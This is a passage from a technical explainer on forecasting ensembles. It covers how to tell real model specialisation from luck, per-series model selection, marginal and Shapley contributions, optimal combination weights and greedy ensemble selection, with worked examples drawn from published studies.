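Some of this improvement came from mixing the forecasts, without having to find the right model. The same mixture with equal, fixed weights had a CRPS of 0.507, nearly halfway from Moirai 2's score to the full method's. Changing the weights helped most on web and cloud data, where it cut MASE from 0.737 to 0.690, and made almost no difference on nature and sales data.

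The model with the largest weight in Synapse matched the hindsight pick on 23.5% of steps, while a random choice among six would match on 16.7%. So the method had some ability to find the best model, but not much. Matching the hindsight pick is also a poor guide to accuracy. Das and colleagues ran the same test on a median ensemble, treating the model nearest to the ensemble's forecast as its choice. It matched on only 10.7% of steps, worse than chance, yet the ensemble's CRPS was 0.517, almost the same as Moirai 2's. This is probably because a model in the middle of the group is closest to the truth only when the outcome also lands in the middle. When all six forecasts are too low or too high, the closest is always the highest or the lowest.

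### Separating specialisation from luck

The most direct test is to repeat the comparison on later data. A researcher computes B's error minus A's for each dataset in two successive windows, then correlates the two sets of differences across datasets. If the variation is all noise, the correlation should be near zero. In the worked example with one window, it should be about 0.36, the lasting share of the variance. With 50 datasets, chance alone would keep the correlation between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of studies, so it would rarely produce 0.36. With 30 datasets, as in Jerome and Simon's study, the range widens to about ±0.36, and the same amount of specialisation would be easy to miss.

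A positive correlation isn't quite enough to show that B is a specialist. In every window, A might lead by a lot on some datasets and by a little on others, without B ever being truly ahead. To count as a specialist, B should tend to win in the second window on the datasets it won in the first.

Another approach is to ask how far an average difference could be due to the particular datasets in the benchmark. The paired bootstrap that Shchur and colleagues use for fev-bench works as follows:

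1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, allowing repeats, and keep the scores of all models on each task together.
2. Recompute one model's win rate against another, or its average reduction in error.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the whole bootstrap range for a win rate lies above 50%, the model's lead is unlikely to depend on a few lucky tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, and pairing removes that shared difficulty by comparing two models on the same tasks. But the bootstrap concerns the average over tasks, so it can show that model A is better overall, but not whether model B has a lasting advantage on some tasks.

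*Which Past Matters?* (2026) applies a paired bootstrap to stock-return forecasts over 22 months. It compares models trained on a sample of past data points with models trained on an unbroken run, using the rank correlation between forecast and actual returns. In one comparison, the sampled-history model won 13 of the 22 months, with an average gain of 0.579 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.011 to 1.226, which includes zero. A fair coin would win 13 or more of 22 months about 26% of the time, so the number of wins could also be due to chance.

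Only one of the five comparisons in *Which Past Matters?* had an interval entirely above zero, from 0.028 to 0.632, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.035. The Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.01 here, so this result would not be significant after correction. The paper makes no such correction and describes the comparisons as exploratory.

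The problem is worse on a large benchmark. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still produce about five "significant" differences. Researchers looking for specialists also split the data by domain, frequency or horizon, and each split adds chances for a model to win by chance.

Held-out selection is the test closest to what a forecaster needs. The researcher picks a model for each dataset using only validation data, scores the choices on later data, and compares the result with using one model throughout. That single model must also be chosen using only validation data, or it will have the benefit of hindsight. Bootstrapping the difference over datasets then gives a range for the achievable gain from selection.

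### Do rankings repeat?

The evidence is mixed and depends heavily on how much data goes into each ranking. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, studied a competition to forecast 28 days of retail sales. The data had 30,490 series, each for one product in one store, plus totals at eleven higher levels, up to a single series for all sales. They randomly split the series into two halves, ranked the methods on each half, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

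The correlation for the top five methods, averaged over 76 such splits, was only 0.29 on the competition's official measure. That measure gives each of the twelve levels equal weight, so the one series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product series together. When Hewamalage and colleagues took a plain average of MASE over all series, the correlation rose to 1.00. A benchmark with tens of thousands of series can therefore give an unreliable ranking if a few of them determine the result.

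They also compared the first 14 days of the test period with the last 14. For the top 50 methods, the correlation between the two halves was −0.14 on the official measure but 0.74 for the product series alone. The −0.14 probably overstates the instability. These 50 methods were the best over the full 28 days, and among methods with similar totals, one that did better in the first half must have done worse in the second. The two halves also test different forecast horizons. Still, the product-level result suggests that with enough comparable series, methods can keep their ranking at least from one fortnight to the next.

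Rankings of pretrained models seem to change more. On *LiveHouse-TS*, which scores forecasts made before the outcomes exist, the lead by CRPS passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS over four successive weeks. Over the preceding month, Moirai 2 and Toto were the top two by CRPS on ten datasets, while TimesFM-2.5 had an average rank of 9.20 out of 12, behind ARIMA.

Such a large reversal is hard to interpret. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank for root mean squared error in that same month, so its single-number forecasts were good. It also had the best CRPS rank of eleven models in the first results from *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026), another live benchmark, which uses activity on 400 popular GitHub repositories. The poor CRPS on LiveHouse-TS may therefore partly reflect how that benchmark processed the model's forecast ranges. *Impermanent* is meant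 to track whether early leads last, but its first results stop in February 2026 and cover too short a period to tell.

Resampling can also estimate how secure a win is. *Learning to forecast* (2022) analyses a challenge in which 21 participants forecast a German stock index, temperature and wind. It resamples the forecast dates 10,000 times and ranks the participants each time. The actual winner came first in 48.5% of the resamples and in the top five in at least 99%, while the actual runner-up came first in 31.8%. The results were therefore good evidence that the winner was a strong forecaster, but only weak evidence that they were the best in the challenge.

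In some fields, even a high ranking may be a poor guide to later performance. Poddig, Baitinger and Fieberg, in *Relative performance persistence of financial forecasting models and its economic implications*, found no persistence among the top-ranked models for forecasting investment returns. Most groups further down the ranking did show some persistence, so past results may be more useful for dropping bad models than for picking the best one.

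### Selecting a model for each series

Repeated rankings don't by themselves establish specialisation, since one model could be the best on every dataset each time. Robert Fildes tested for specialisation more directly in 1989, in *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules*, using 263 series from one organisation. He compared individual selection, which picks a method for each series, with aggregate selection, which picks one method for all of them. They were about equally accurate at short horizons. Individual selection did better at longer ones, but its advantage mostly disappeared when aggregate selection drew on a wide range of series and time periods.

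Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, ran a larger test on 998 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition, each 126 months long. Their twelve methods included ARIMA, Theta and several forms of exponential smoothing. They used the first 48 months for initial training and the next 42 for validation, then forecast up to 18 months ahead through the test period, updating the models and the choice of method each month. They repeated the comparison for every pool of two to twelve methods, 4,083 in all.

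| Approach | Median percentage error |
|---|---|
| Best method for each series, in hindsight | 5.3 |
| Individual selection | 7.2 |
| Aggregate selection | 7.4 |
| Equal-weight combination | 7.6 |

Hindsight appears to offer an improvement of 2.1 points over aggregate selection, and individual selection earned 0.2 of it, or about a tenth. The gain was small but consistent. Among pools whose methods made fairly different errors, individual selection beat aggregate selection in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the pool. (These pools share methods and series, so they are not thousands of independent confirmations.)

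That success depended on how Fildes and Petropoulos measured past accuracy. The figures above come from averaging validation errors over all 18 horizons. Choosing by accuracy one month ahead beat aggregate selection in only 50% to 67% of the same pools, choosing by accuracy at the horizon being forecast in 45% to 55%, and choosing the method that best fitted the past data in 6% to 28%. The weak result for matching the horizon is the most surprising. That rule bases each choice on far fewer errors, and the extra noise seems to have outweighed the benefit of the closer match.

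They also measured how stable the methods' ranking was on each series, by correlating the ranking at each forecast date with the average ranking over all dates. The median correlation was 0.45, and the range was 0.01 to 0.91. These figures probably overstate stability, because the average includes the date being compared with it, and 18-month forecasts made a month apart cover mostly the same months. Individual selection beat an equal-weight combination in about 84% of pools on the quarter of series with the most stable rankings, and in about 50% on the rest.

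Individual selection also helped more when no method was clearly ahead. Fildes and Petropoulos split the series into those where Theta ranked among the top three methods in validation and those where it did not. Individual selection beat aggregate selection in about 48% of pools in the first group and over 80% in the second.

A selector can have the lowest average error across many series without being the most accurate on any one of them. Medeiros and Pinto (2025), in *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts*, trained one to choose among 61 models' forecasts for 414 hourly series from the M4 competition. Its mean squared error was 15.2, against 16.1 for the best entrant, although it was not the most accurate on any single series. But the comparison favours the selector, because it could learn from the models' errors earlier in the 48-hour test period, while the entrants had to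 forecast all 48 hours in advance.

When there is little history, selecting one method can be less accurate than a simple average of several. Fildes and Petropoulos tested their selection rules on 251 monthly series from a British maker of household and personal care products, each only 40 months long. Individual selection had a median error of 29.3%, compared with 31.4% for aggregate selection and 27.8% for an equal-weight combination. With only 12 or 13 past forecast dates on which to judge each method, averaging was safer than relying on the apparent specialist.

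## How a model that is worse on average can add accuracy

A model that is less accurate on average can improve a portfolio in two ways. It may be much more accurate than the others on a few datasets, which helps if the forecaster can tell beforehand which datasets those are. It may also make different errors from the stronger models, so that averaging the forecasts cancels part of the errors, even if it is never the best model on any dataset.

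### Being far ahead on a few datasets

Suppose three models have the following errors on four datasets.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| Model B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.0025 |
| Model G | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.2000 |
| Best of the three | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9475 |

Model G has by far the worst mean error. But a forecaster who used the best model on each dataset would have a mean error of 0.9475, and removing G would raise it by 0.045, to 0.9925. Removing B would raise it by 0.0025, because B is the best model only on dataset 2, where A is almost as good.

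These increases are the models' marginal contributions. If E(P) is the mean error of a portfolio P when the forecaster uses its best member on each dataset, the marginal contribution of model k is

$$c_k = E(P \setminus \{k\}) - E(P),$$

where P \ {k} is the portfolio without k. G contributes 0.045, A contributes 0.010 and B contributes 0.0025. A forecaster with room for two models who went by mean error would keep A and B, for a hindsight error of 0.9925. Keeping A and G would give 0.95.

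A model's marginal contribution depends on the rest of the portfolio. If the portfolio included a second copy of G, removing either copy alone would not change accuracy, so each would have a marginal contribution of zero, although removing both would still worsen accuracy by 0.045.

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster always picks the best model for each dataset. Using G on dataset 1 would lower the mean error by 0.045, but using it by mistake on dataset 3 would raise it by 0.075, so a forecaster who did both would have a higher mean error than without G in the portfolio.

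### Marginal contribution in other algorithm portfolios

Computer scientists have studied this measure on problems where the best algorithm varies from case to case. John Rice formulated the general task of choosing an algorithm for each case in 1976. Lindauer, Hoos and colleagues (2015) write that many areas of computing have several algorithms with complementary strengths, so none dominates on every kind of problem.

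One such area is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) studied solvers from a 2011 competition using SATzilla, a selector that measures features of a formula and picks a solver for it. They rebuilt SATzilla without each solver in turn and recorded the change in the share of problems solved, excluding problems that no solver could handle.

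A solver called Sol came 11th of 24 in the competition's category for hand-crafted problems, but removing it lowered SATzilla's performance there by 8.1 percentage points, more than removing any other solver did. In the category for practical applications, removing the winner lowered performance by only 0.4 points, because the other solvers were good at much the same problems.

Xu and colleagues also found a real case like the two copies of G. Two of their solvers were nearly identical versions of a program called March. Removing either one lowered the portfolio's performance by at most 0.2 points, but removing both lowered it by 4.0 points.

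Their results also show how much a real selector can differ from a perfect one. On the hand-crafted problems, a perfect selector would have lost nothing without the solver Glucose2, but SATzilla lost 3.6 points, presumably because Glucose2 often solved problems for which SATzilla would otherwise have chosen badly. On randomly generated problems, removing one solver improved SATzilla by 0.4 points, although a perfect selector would have lost 0.2. The same could happen in a forecasting portfolio, so a model's contribution to a perfect selector is only a rough guide to what it will add in practice.

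Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, objected that marginal contribution gives similar algorithms too little credit. In the 2014 competition, two versions of a solver called Riss each solved 172 of the 300 hand-crafted problems, yet both had marginal contributions of zero. The researchers proposed using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward. An algorithm's Shapley value is the amount it improves the portfolio when it joins, averaged over every possible order of adding the algorithms one at a time to an empty portfolio.

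The two measures can rank models very differently. If an empty portfolio uses a fallback forecast with an error of 1.50 on every dataset, the Shapley values for the three models above are 0.213 for A, 0.208 for B and 0.131 for G, so G drops from first place to last. (A different fallback error would change all three values by the same amount, so the order would stay the same.) Each model joins first in a third of the orders, which is when a low average error helps it most. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share out credit, but the marginal contribution is more useful to a forecaster who already runs A and B and is considering G.

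### Four models for weekly data

Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2020), in *A Strong Baseline for Weekly Time Series Forecasting*, measured marginal contributions in forecasting itself. Weekly data are awkward because the yearly cycle is about 52.18 weeks long, too long for standard exponential smoothing or ARIMA to handle well. They chose four models partly for accuracy and partly for diversity:

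- TBATS, a form of exponential smoothing that represents the yearly cycle with sine and cosine waves
- DHR-ARIMA, an ARIMA model with similar waves added
- Theta, which in this study had no seasonal pattern at all
- a recurrent neural network (RNN), the only one of the four that trained across all the series in a dataset.

They used the test errors to pick the best of the four models for each series, then repeated this with each model left out in turn. The table gives results for three of their six datasets, in mean MASE. "Loss" is the rise in this hindsight error when the model is removed.

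| Model | M4 weekly, alone | M4 weekly, loss | Traffic, alone | Traffic, loss | Solar, alone | Solar, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBATS | 2.249 | 0.087 | 1.149 | 0.006 | 0.910 | 0.094 |
| DHR-ARIMA | 2.418 | 0.103 | 1.023 | 0.183 | 0.991 | 0.024 |
| RNN | 2.482 | 0.175 | 1.128 | 0.016 | 1.422 | 0.000 |
| Theta | 2.734 | 0.087 | 1.122 | 0.009 | 1.224 | 0.002 |

On the M4 weekly data, Theta was the worst model alone and TBATS the best, yet removing either raised the hindsight error by the same amount, from 1.561 to 1.648. The RNN ranked third alone but contributed the most, probably because it was trained on all the series together, while the other three models were fitted to each series separately. On the solar data, the RNN was far less accurate than the others and contributed nothing despite this difference.

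Luck inflates these contributions because the best model is chosen in hindsight. Removing one of four equally good models with independent errors would still raise the hindsight error by about 0.18 standard deviations. The figures for Theta on the M4 data are therefore consistent with some specialisation but don't prove it.

### Making different errors on the same dataset

A model can also help without ever being the best choice. *The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, explained how and tested the idea on forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Bates and Granger observed that people with two forecasts usually try to find the better one and discard the other. They considered this a mistake if the aim is accuracy, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may draw on variables that the better forecast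 ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They added that a different assumption alone does not always make the combination more accurate than the better forecast.

Their result for two models takes only a few steps. Let the stronger model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and the weaker model's $\sigma_2$, with correlation $\rho$ between them. Both models are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. If the weaker model gets weight w and the stronger gets 1 − w, the combined error is

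$$e = (1-w)\,e_1 + w\,e_2,$$

which also averages zero. Its variance, which here is the same as its mean squared error, is

$$V(w) = (1-w)^2\sigma_1^2 + w^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the weaker model:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are always identical. The sign of the weight therefore depends on the numerator, and the weaker model earns a positive weight exactly when

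$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

A weaker model whose typical error is 1.5 times the stronger model's deserves some weight as long as the correlation between their errors is below two thirds. If its typical error is twice the stronger model's, the correlation must be below one half.

In the table, $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 1.5$, so the stronger model alone has an error variance of 1 and the weaker model alone has 2.25.

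| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the weaker model | Error variance with best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.813 |
| 0.3 | 0.234 | 0.871 | 1.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.964 | 1.188 |
| 0.667 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.313 |
| 0.8 | −0.235 | 0.953 | 1.413 |

At a correlation of 0.3, giving the weaker model 23.4% of the weight cuts the error variance by about 13%, making the typical error about 7% smaller. Equal weights give a variance of 1.0375, slightly worse than the stronger model alone. In this example, equal weights help only if the correlation is below 0.25. *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (2020) derives criteria for when a plain average beats the individual forecasts and checks its main results on simulated data and the M4 series.

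With the best weights, the combination can never have a higher error variance than the stronger model, because giving the weaker model no weight (w = 0) reproduces the stronger model exactly (lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts*, "Diversification Pays"). In practice, forecasters have to estimate the variances and the correlation, and Timmermann (2006) notes in *Forecast Combinations* that simple combinations that ignore correlations often beat attempts to estimate the best weights.

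### What a negative weight means

At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the weaker model is negative. A negative weight makes sense when both models tend to miss on the same side and the weaker one misses by more. Suppose the weaker model's error is always 1.5 times the stronger model's. On a day when a bakery sells 42 loaves, the stronger model forecasts 50 and the weaker one 54, so they miss by 8 and 12. The formula gives the weaker model a weight of −2 and the stronger a weight of 3, and the combined forecast is 3 × 50 − 2 × 54 = 42, which matches the sales. The weaker forecast is useful because we can tell from the gap between the two forecasts how far both have overshot.

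Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights arise mainly when forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate, and that the best weights are very unstable in those cases. For example, if the standard deviations of the errors are 1 and 1.1, the best weight on the weaker model is 0.04 at a correlation of 0.90 and −0.38 at 0.95. A small mistake in estimating the correlation would therefore change the forecast substantially. This is a good reason for the usual practice of forbidding negative weights, though Radchenko and colleagues also found that allowing slightly negative ones often improved forecasts of European inflation, growth and unemployment.

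Under that practice, a weaker model in the example gets no weight if its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the stronger model's, so dropping it does not reduce the portfolio's accuracy.

### Adding a different model or a better one

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, credits Newbold and Granger with extending the method to more than two forecasts in 1974. If Σ is the matrix of the errors' variances and covariances and **1** is a column of ones, the best weights are

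$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Suppose models A and B each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because they are two versions of exponential smoothing. Model G's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, but a correlation of only 0.2 with A's errors and with B's.

| Portfolio | Best weights | Error variance |
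|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.000 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.950 |
| A and G | 0.736, 0.264 | 0.815 |
| A, B and G | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.788 |

A forecaster who has A and can add one model should add G, even though G's error variance is more than twice B's. Removing G from the full portfolio raises the portfolio's error variance by 0.163, while removing B raises it by 0.028. Equal weights on all three models give an error variance of 0.806, so most of G's benefit remains even without the best weights.

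These results hold even if the errors are not normally distributed. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) points out that, under squared error, the best weights depend only on the means, variances and covariances of the errors. But the results do depend on how the forecaster scores errors. The *Forecast combinations* review describes how the best weights can change a lot if the scoring penalizes forecasting too low more than forecasting too high, or if the errors are skewed.

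They also assume that the forecasts are unbiased. A model's poor average accuracy may come from a bias that the combiner can easily correct. For example, if a model always forecasts six loaves too many, subtracting six from each forecast makes it perfect. In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan proposed regressing the outcomes on the forecasts with a constant term, which can absorb such a bias. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) compares this approach with versions that force the weights to sum to one.

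### Why an average beats its average member

The Bates–Granger formula relies on correlations measured over many forecasts. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found a related identity that holds for each forecast. They called it a decomposition into error and "ambiguity", meaning the spread of the members' forecasts around the combined one.

Let $\bar y = \sum_k w_k \hat y_k$ be the combined forecast, with weights that sum to one, and let y be the outcome. Each model's error splits into two parts:

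$$\hat y_k - y = (\hat y_k - \bar y) + (\bar y - y).$$

Now square both sides, multiply by $w_k$ and add up over the models. The cross term is $2(\bar y - y)\sum_k w_k(\hat y_k - \bar y)$, which is zero because the weighted deviations from a weighted average always cancel. Rearranging what is left gives

$$(\bar y - y)^2 = \sum_k w_k(\hat y_k - y)^2 - \sum_k w_k(\hat y_k - \bar y)^2.$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. In the earlier bakery example, two models forecast 40 and 50 loaves and the bakery sold 46. The squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. Each forecast is five away from their average of 45, so the spread is 5² = 25, and the squared error of the average is 26 − 25 = 1. With forecasts of 50 and 54, the average squared error is 40 and the spread is 4, so the squared error of the average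 is 36.

If none of the weights are negative, the spread can't be negative either, so the combined forecast is always at least as accurate as its average member. It can still be less accurate than its best member. With forecasts of 50 and 54, for example, the better model has a squared error of 16 and the combination has a squared error of 36. The combination beats its best member only if the spread is larger than the gap between the average member's squared error and the best member's.

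The identity holds only for squared error, but the guarantee also holds for absolute error, and therefore for MASE, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. The two are equal when all the errors have the same sign, and the averaged forecast is then only as accurate as the average member.

Godahewa and colleagues also tested an equal-weight average of their four models, which beat the best single model on one dataset but not on another. On the M4 weekly data, the combination had a MASE of 2.142, compared with 2.249 for TBATS, the best model, even though a quarter of the weight went to Theta, the worst. The four models' average MASE was 2.471. On the solar data, the combination scored 1.119, the four models averaged 1.137, and TBATS alone scored 0.910. The combination's small gain over the average suggests that the four models' errors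 there were mostly in the same direction.

### Why disagreement is not enough

A model can increase the spread by being wrong, so the decomposition does not imply that forecasters should seek out models that disagree as much as possible. Suppose a third model joins the bakery's original two and forecasts 76 loaves. The spread rises from 25 to about 230, but the average squared error rises from 26 to about 317, and the squared error of the combined forecast rises from 1 to about 87.

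The same holds for random noise. If a model has weight w, adding unrelated noise with variance τ² to its forecasts raises the average squared error by wτ² and the spread by w(1 − w)τ². The extra spread offsets only part of the added error, so the combined error rises by the difference, w²τ². Disagreement helps only when it comes from information or assumptions that make the model right where others are wrong.

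Krogh and Vedelsby saw this trade-off when they trained five identical neural networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 random examples. They withheld a different set of 40 examples from each network to make the networks disagree more. This also left each network with less to learn from, and the ensemble's error was about the same as when they withheld nothing. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

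They also described a condition that the best non-negative weights must meet. For every model with a positive weight, its mean squared error minus its mean squared distance from the combined forecast must equal the combined forecast's mean squared error. In the two-model example with a correlation of 0.3, the weaker model's mean squared error is 2.25 and its mean squared distance is 1.379, while the stronger model's figures are 1 and 0.129. Both differences are 0.871, the error variance of the combined forecast. A model that is too inaccurate or too similar to the rest to meet this condition gets a weight of zero.

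A useful property of the spread is that a forecaster can calculate it before the outcome is known, while the errors have to wait.

### Using disagreement to predict the weights

Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, used this property to set the weights. They measured the diversity of each pair of methods as the mean squared difference between their forecasts over the horizon:

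$$\text{Div}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat y_{i,h} - \hat y_{j,h})^2.$$

The decomposition then becomes

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{comb}} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{MSE}_i - \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\text{Div}_{i,j},$$

which makes it possible to see which pairs of methods supply the spread. For the bakery's two models, the last term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, as before.

Their portfolio had eight statistical methods. For each of the 28 possible pairs, they calculated diversity separately at the upper and lower ends of the methods' forecast ranges. This gave 56 numbers per series, which they scaled so that series of different sizes were comparable. They then trained XGBoost to turn the 56 numbers into eight weights. For comparison, they also used FFORMA to weight the same eight methods. FFORMA came second in the M4 competition and predicts weights from 42 features of a series' history, such as the strength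 of its trend.

On the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, the diversity method had a mean MASE of 1.548, compared with 1.559 for FFORMA and 1.904 for equal weights. A rank-based test found no significant difference between the diversity method and FFORMA. On 955 monthly sales series from a North American food manufacturer, the diversity method scored 0.937, compared with 0.956 for equal weights and 0.960 for FFORMA.

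The large gain over equal weights on the M4 data came partly from a weak baseline. The portfolio included two very simple methods that ignore seasonality, and equal weighting gave them a quarter of the total weight. On hourly series, where the daily cycle matters a lot, equal weights scored 3.33 and the diversity method 0.85. On monthly series, the scores were much closer, at 0.98 and 0.89.

Diversity probably helped in Kang and colleagues' study by showing which methods were specialists for a given series. This differs slightly from their own interpretation, which is that diversity matters for combining forecasts. XGBoost learned to minimise the weighted average of the individual methods' errors, which is the first term of the decomposition and does not depend on whether those errors cancel. But the pattern of disagreement between methods could still reveal what kind of series each one was.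 For instance, if a method that repeats the last value and one that repeats last season's values give very different forecasts, the series is likely to be seasonal, and seasonal methods deserve more weight.

### Removing whole families from an ensemble

A weak model may help an ensemble by being the most accurate on some datasets, by offsetting other models' errors, or both. An ablation test captures the combined effect by removing part of a system and measuring how much performance drops. Shchur and colleagues ran one in 2023 on AutoGluon-TimeSeries, a library that combined statistical models, neural networks and tabular models (mainly gradient-boosted trees), with weights fitted to each dataset's validation data.

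They tested the library on 29 datasets and rescaled the MASE values on each to run from 0 to 1 across the methods compared. The table gives each version's average rescaled error and the number of datasets on which it beat seven outside methods.

| Version | Average rescaled error | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | 0.073 | 19 |
| Without tabular models | 0.085 | 15 |
| Without statistical models | 0.094 | 16 |
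| Without neural networks | 0.124 | 15 |
| Best single model on validation data, no ensemble | 0.177 | 7 |

Every model family improved the ensemble's accuracy, but the statistical models are the most relevant here because they were poor individually. Run alone, automatic versions of exponential smoothing, Theta and ARIMA had average errors of 0.374, 0.427 and 0.612. The ensemble had an average error of 0.094 without statistical models, and including them lowered this to 0.073.

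Combining the three statistical models also improved accuracy. The median of their forecasts had an average error of 0.238, well below the best individual model's 0.374, even though one of the three was as inaccurate as ARIMA.

The smallest of the family effects is the least certain. When Shchur and colleagues cut the time limit from four hours to one, the average error fell from 0.073 to 0.070, so differences of about 0.003 can arise from changes that should hardly matter. Removing the tabular models changed the error by 0.012, about four times as much, but the average rank barely changed, from 2.08 to 2.12. The portfolio contained no pretrained models. Adding a strong one today could well reduce the contributions of all three families, since it might do well on the datasets where they used to do best.

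Keeping every model but using only the one with the best validation score raised the error the most, by 0.104, about twice as much as removing the neural networks did. Having a varied set of models therefore helped much more when the forecaster combined them than when the forecaster picked one.

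## How an ensemble finds and uses specialists

Premise 3 is that a combiner can use validation data to find specialists, or at least hedge by spreading weight over several models. The simplest combiners give every model the same weight everywhere. Others fit weights to a whole dataset, to each series, or to series with particular features. More finely fitted weights can make better use of a specialist, but they need more validation data.

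### Equal averages and medians

An equal-weight average needs no validation data, but it gives a specialist the same influence whether the specialist is much more or much less accurate than the other models. According to *Forecasting Time Series*, part of AutoGluon's documentation, equal weights often work well when the models are about equally accurate, or when there is too little validation data to tell which are better.

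The median of the forecasts needs no validation data either, and it protects better against a broken model. Suppose four models forecast that a shop will sell 40, 41, 42 and 43 umbrellas, and a fault makes a fifth model forecast 400. The mean is 113.2 and the median is 42. Now suppose the fifth model is instead a specialist that uses the weather forecast. It predicts 60 because rain is coming, and the shop sells 60. The mean is 45.2, but the median is still 42. A median can leave a lone specialist with even less influence than an average does, and so can a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest.

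Researchers have not settled whether the mean or the median of the individual forecasts is more accurate. The *Forecast combinations* review cites one study that found no significant difference, one that favoured the mean and two that favoured the median. Trimmed means looked most useful when the individual forecasts varied a lot.

### Greedy ensemble selection

Model selection is the simplest way to use validation data. It needs one validation error per model and gives a specialist either all of the weight or none. If two models have validation errors of 0.80 and 0.81, their weights are 1 and 0, and a slightly different validation window could reverse them. Fitted weights usually change only a little when the validation errors change slightly.

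A popular way to fit weights is greedy ensemble selection, which Caruana and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*. They designed it for libraries of thousands of models, trained with different algorithms and settings, and tested it on seven problems and ten measures of performance. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For each candidate, calculate the validation error that the ensemble would have if that model joined, with every member counting equally.
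3. Add the model that gives the lowest error. A model can join more than once.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of picks, then keep whichever ensemble along the way had the lowest validation error.
5. Divide the number of times each model appears by the total number of picks in that ensemble. The result is the model's weight.

Suppose a bakery has three models and four validation days. The table gives each model's errors in loaves, with a plus sign when the forecast was too high.

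| Model | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −2 | +4 | −2 | 3.00 |
| B | +6 | −3 | +5 | −3 | 4.25 |
| C | −6 | +4 | −5 | +4 | 4.75 |

The next table gives the ensemble's mean absolute error after each possible pick.

| Pick | If A joins | If B joins | If C joins | Ensemble after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 4.75 | A |
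| 2 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 0.88 | A, C |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 2.17 | A, A, C |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 0.88 | A, A, C, C |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.65 | A, A, A, C, C |

Model C has the highest error of the three, but the algorithm picks it second because its forecasts are too low on the days when A's are too high. Model B is more accurate than C but is never picked, because its errors follow the same pattern as A's and are slightly larger. The algorithm does not stop the first time the error rises, because the fourth pick raises the ensemble's error but makes possible a fifth that reduces it to its lowest level so far. After five picks, A has a weight of 0.6 and C has 0.4.

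With five picks, weights can change only in steps of 0.2. AutoGluon, which uses greedy selection by default, makes 100 picks, so a model can have a weight as small as 0.01. Forecasters can also choose which error to minimise, such as MASE or SQL.

On a dataset where a specialist is far ahead, greedy selection picks it first and then many more times, but may never pick it on other datasets. Each model's weight applies to the whole dataset, however, so a model that forecasts umbrella sales very well and bread sales poorly gets the same compromise weight for both products.

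The bakery's final error of 0.30 is also probably lower than the error it would get on new days. The algorithm searched for a mixture whose errors cancelled on those four days, and they are unlikely to cancel as well on the next four. With thousands of validation values, this bias is much smaller.

Forecasters can also work in the other direction, starting with the full portfolio and removing models. Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, describe a method of this kind that scores a set of M models by

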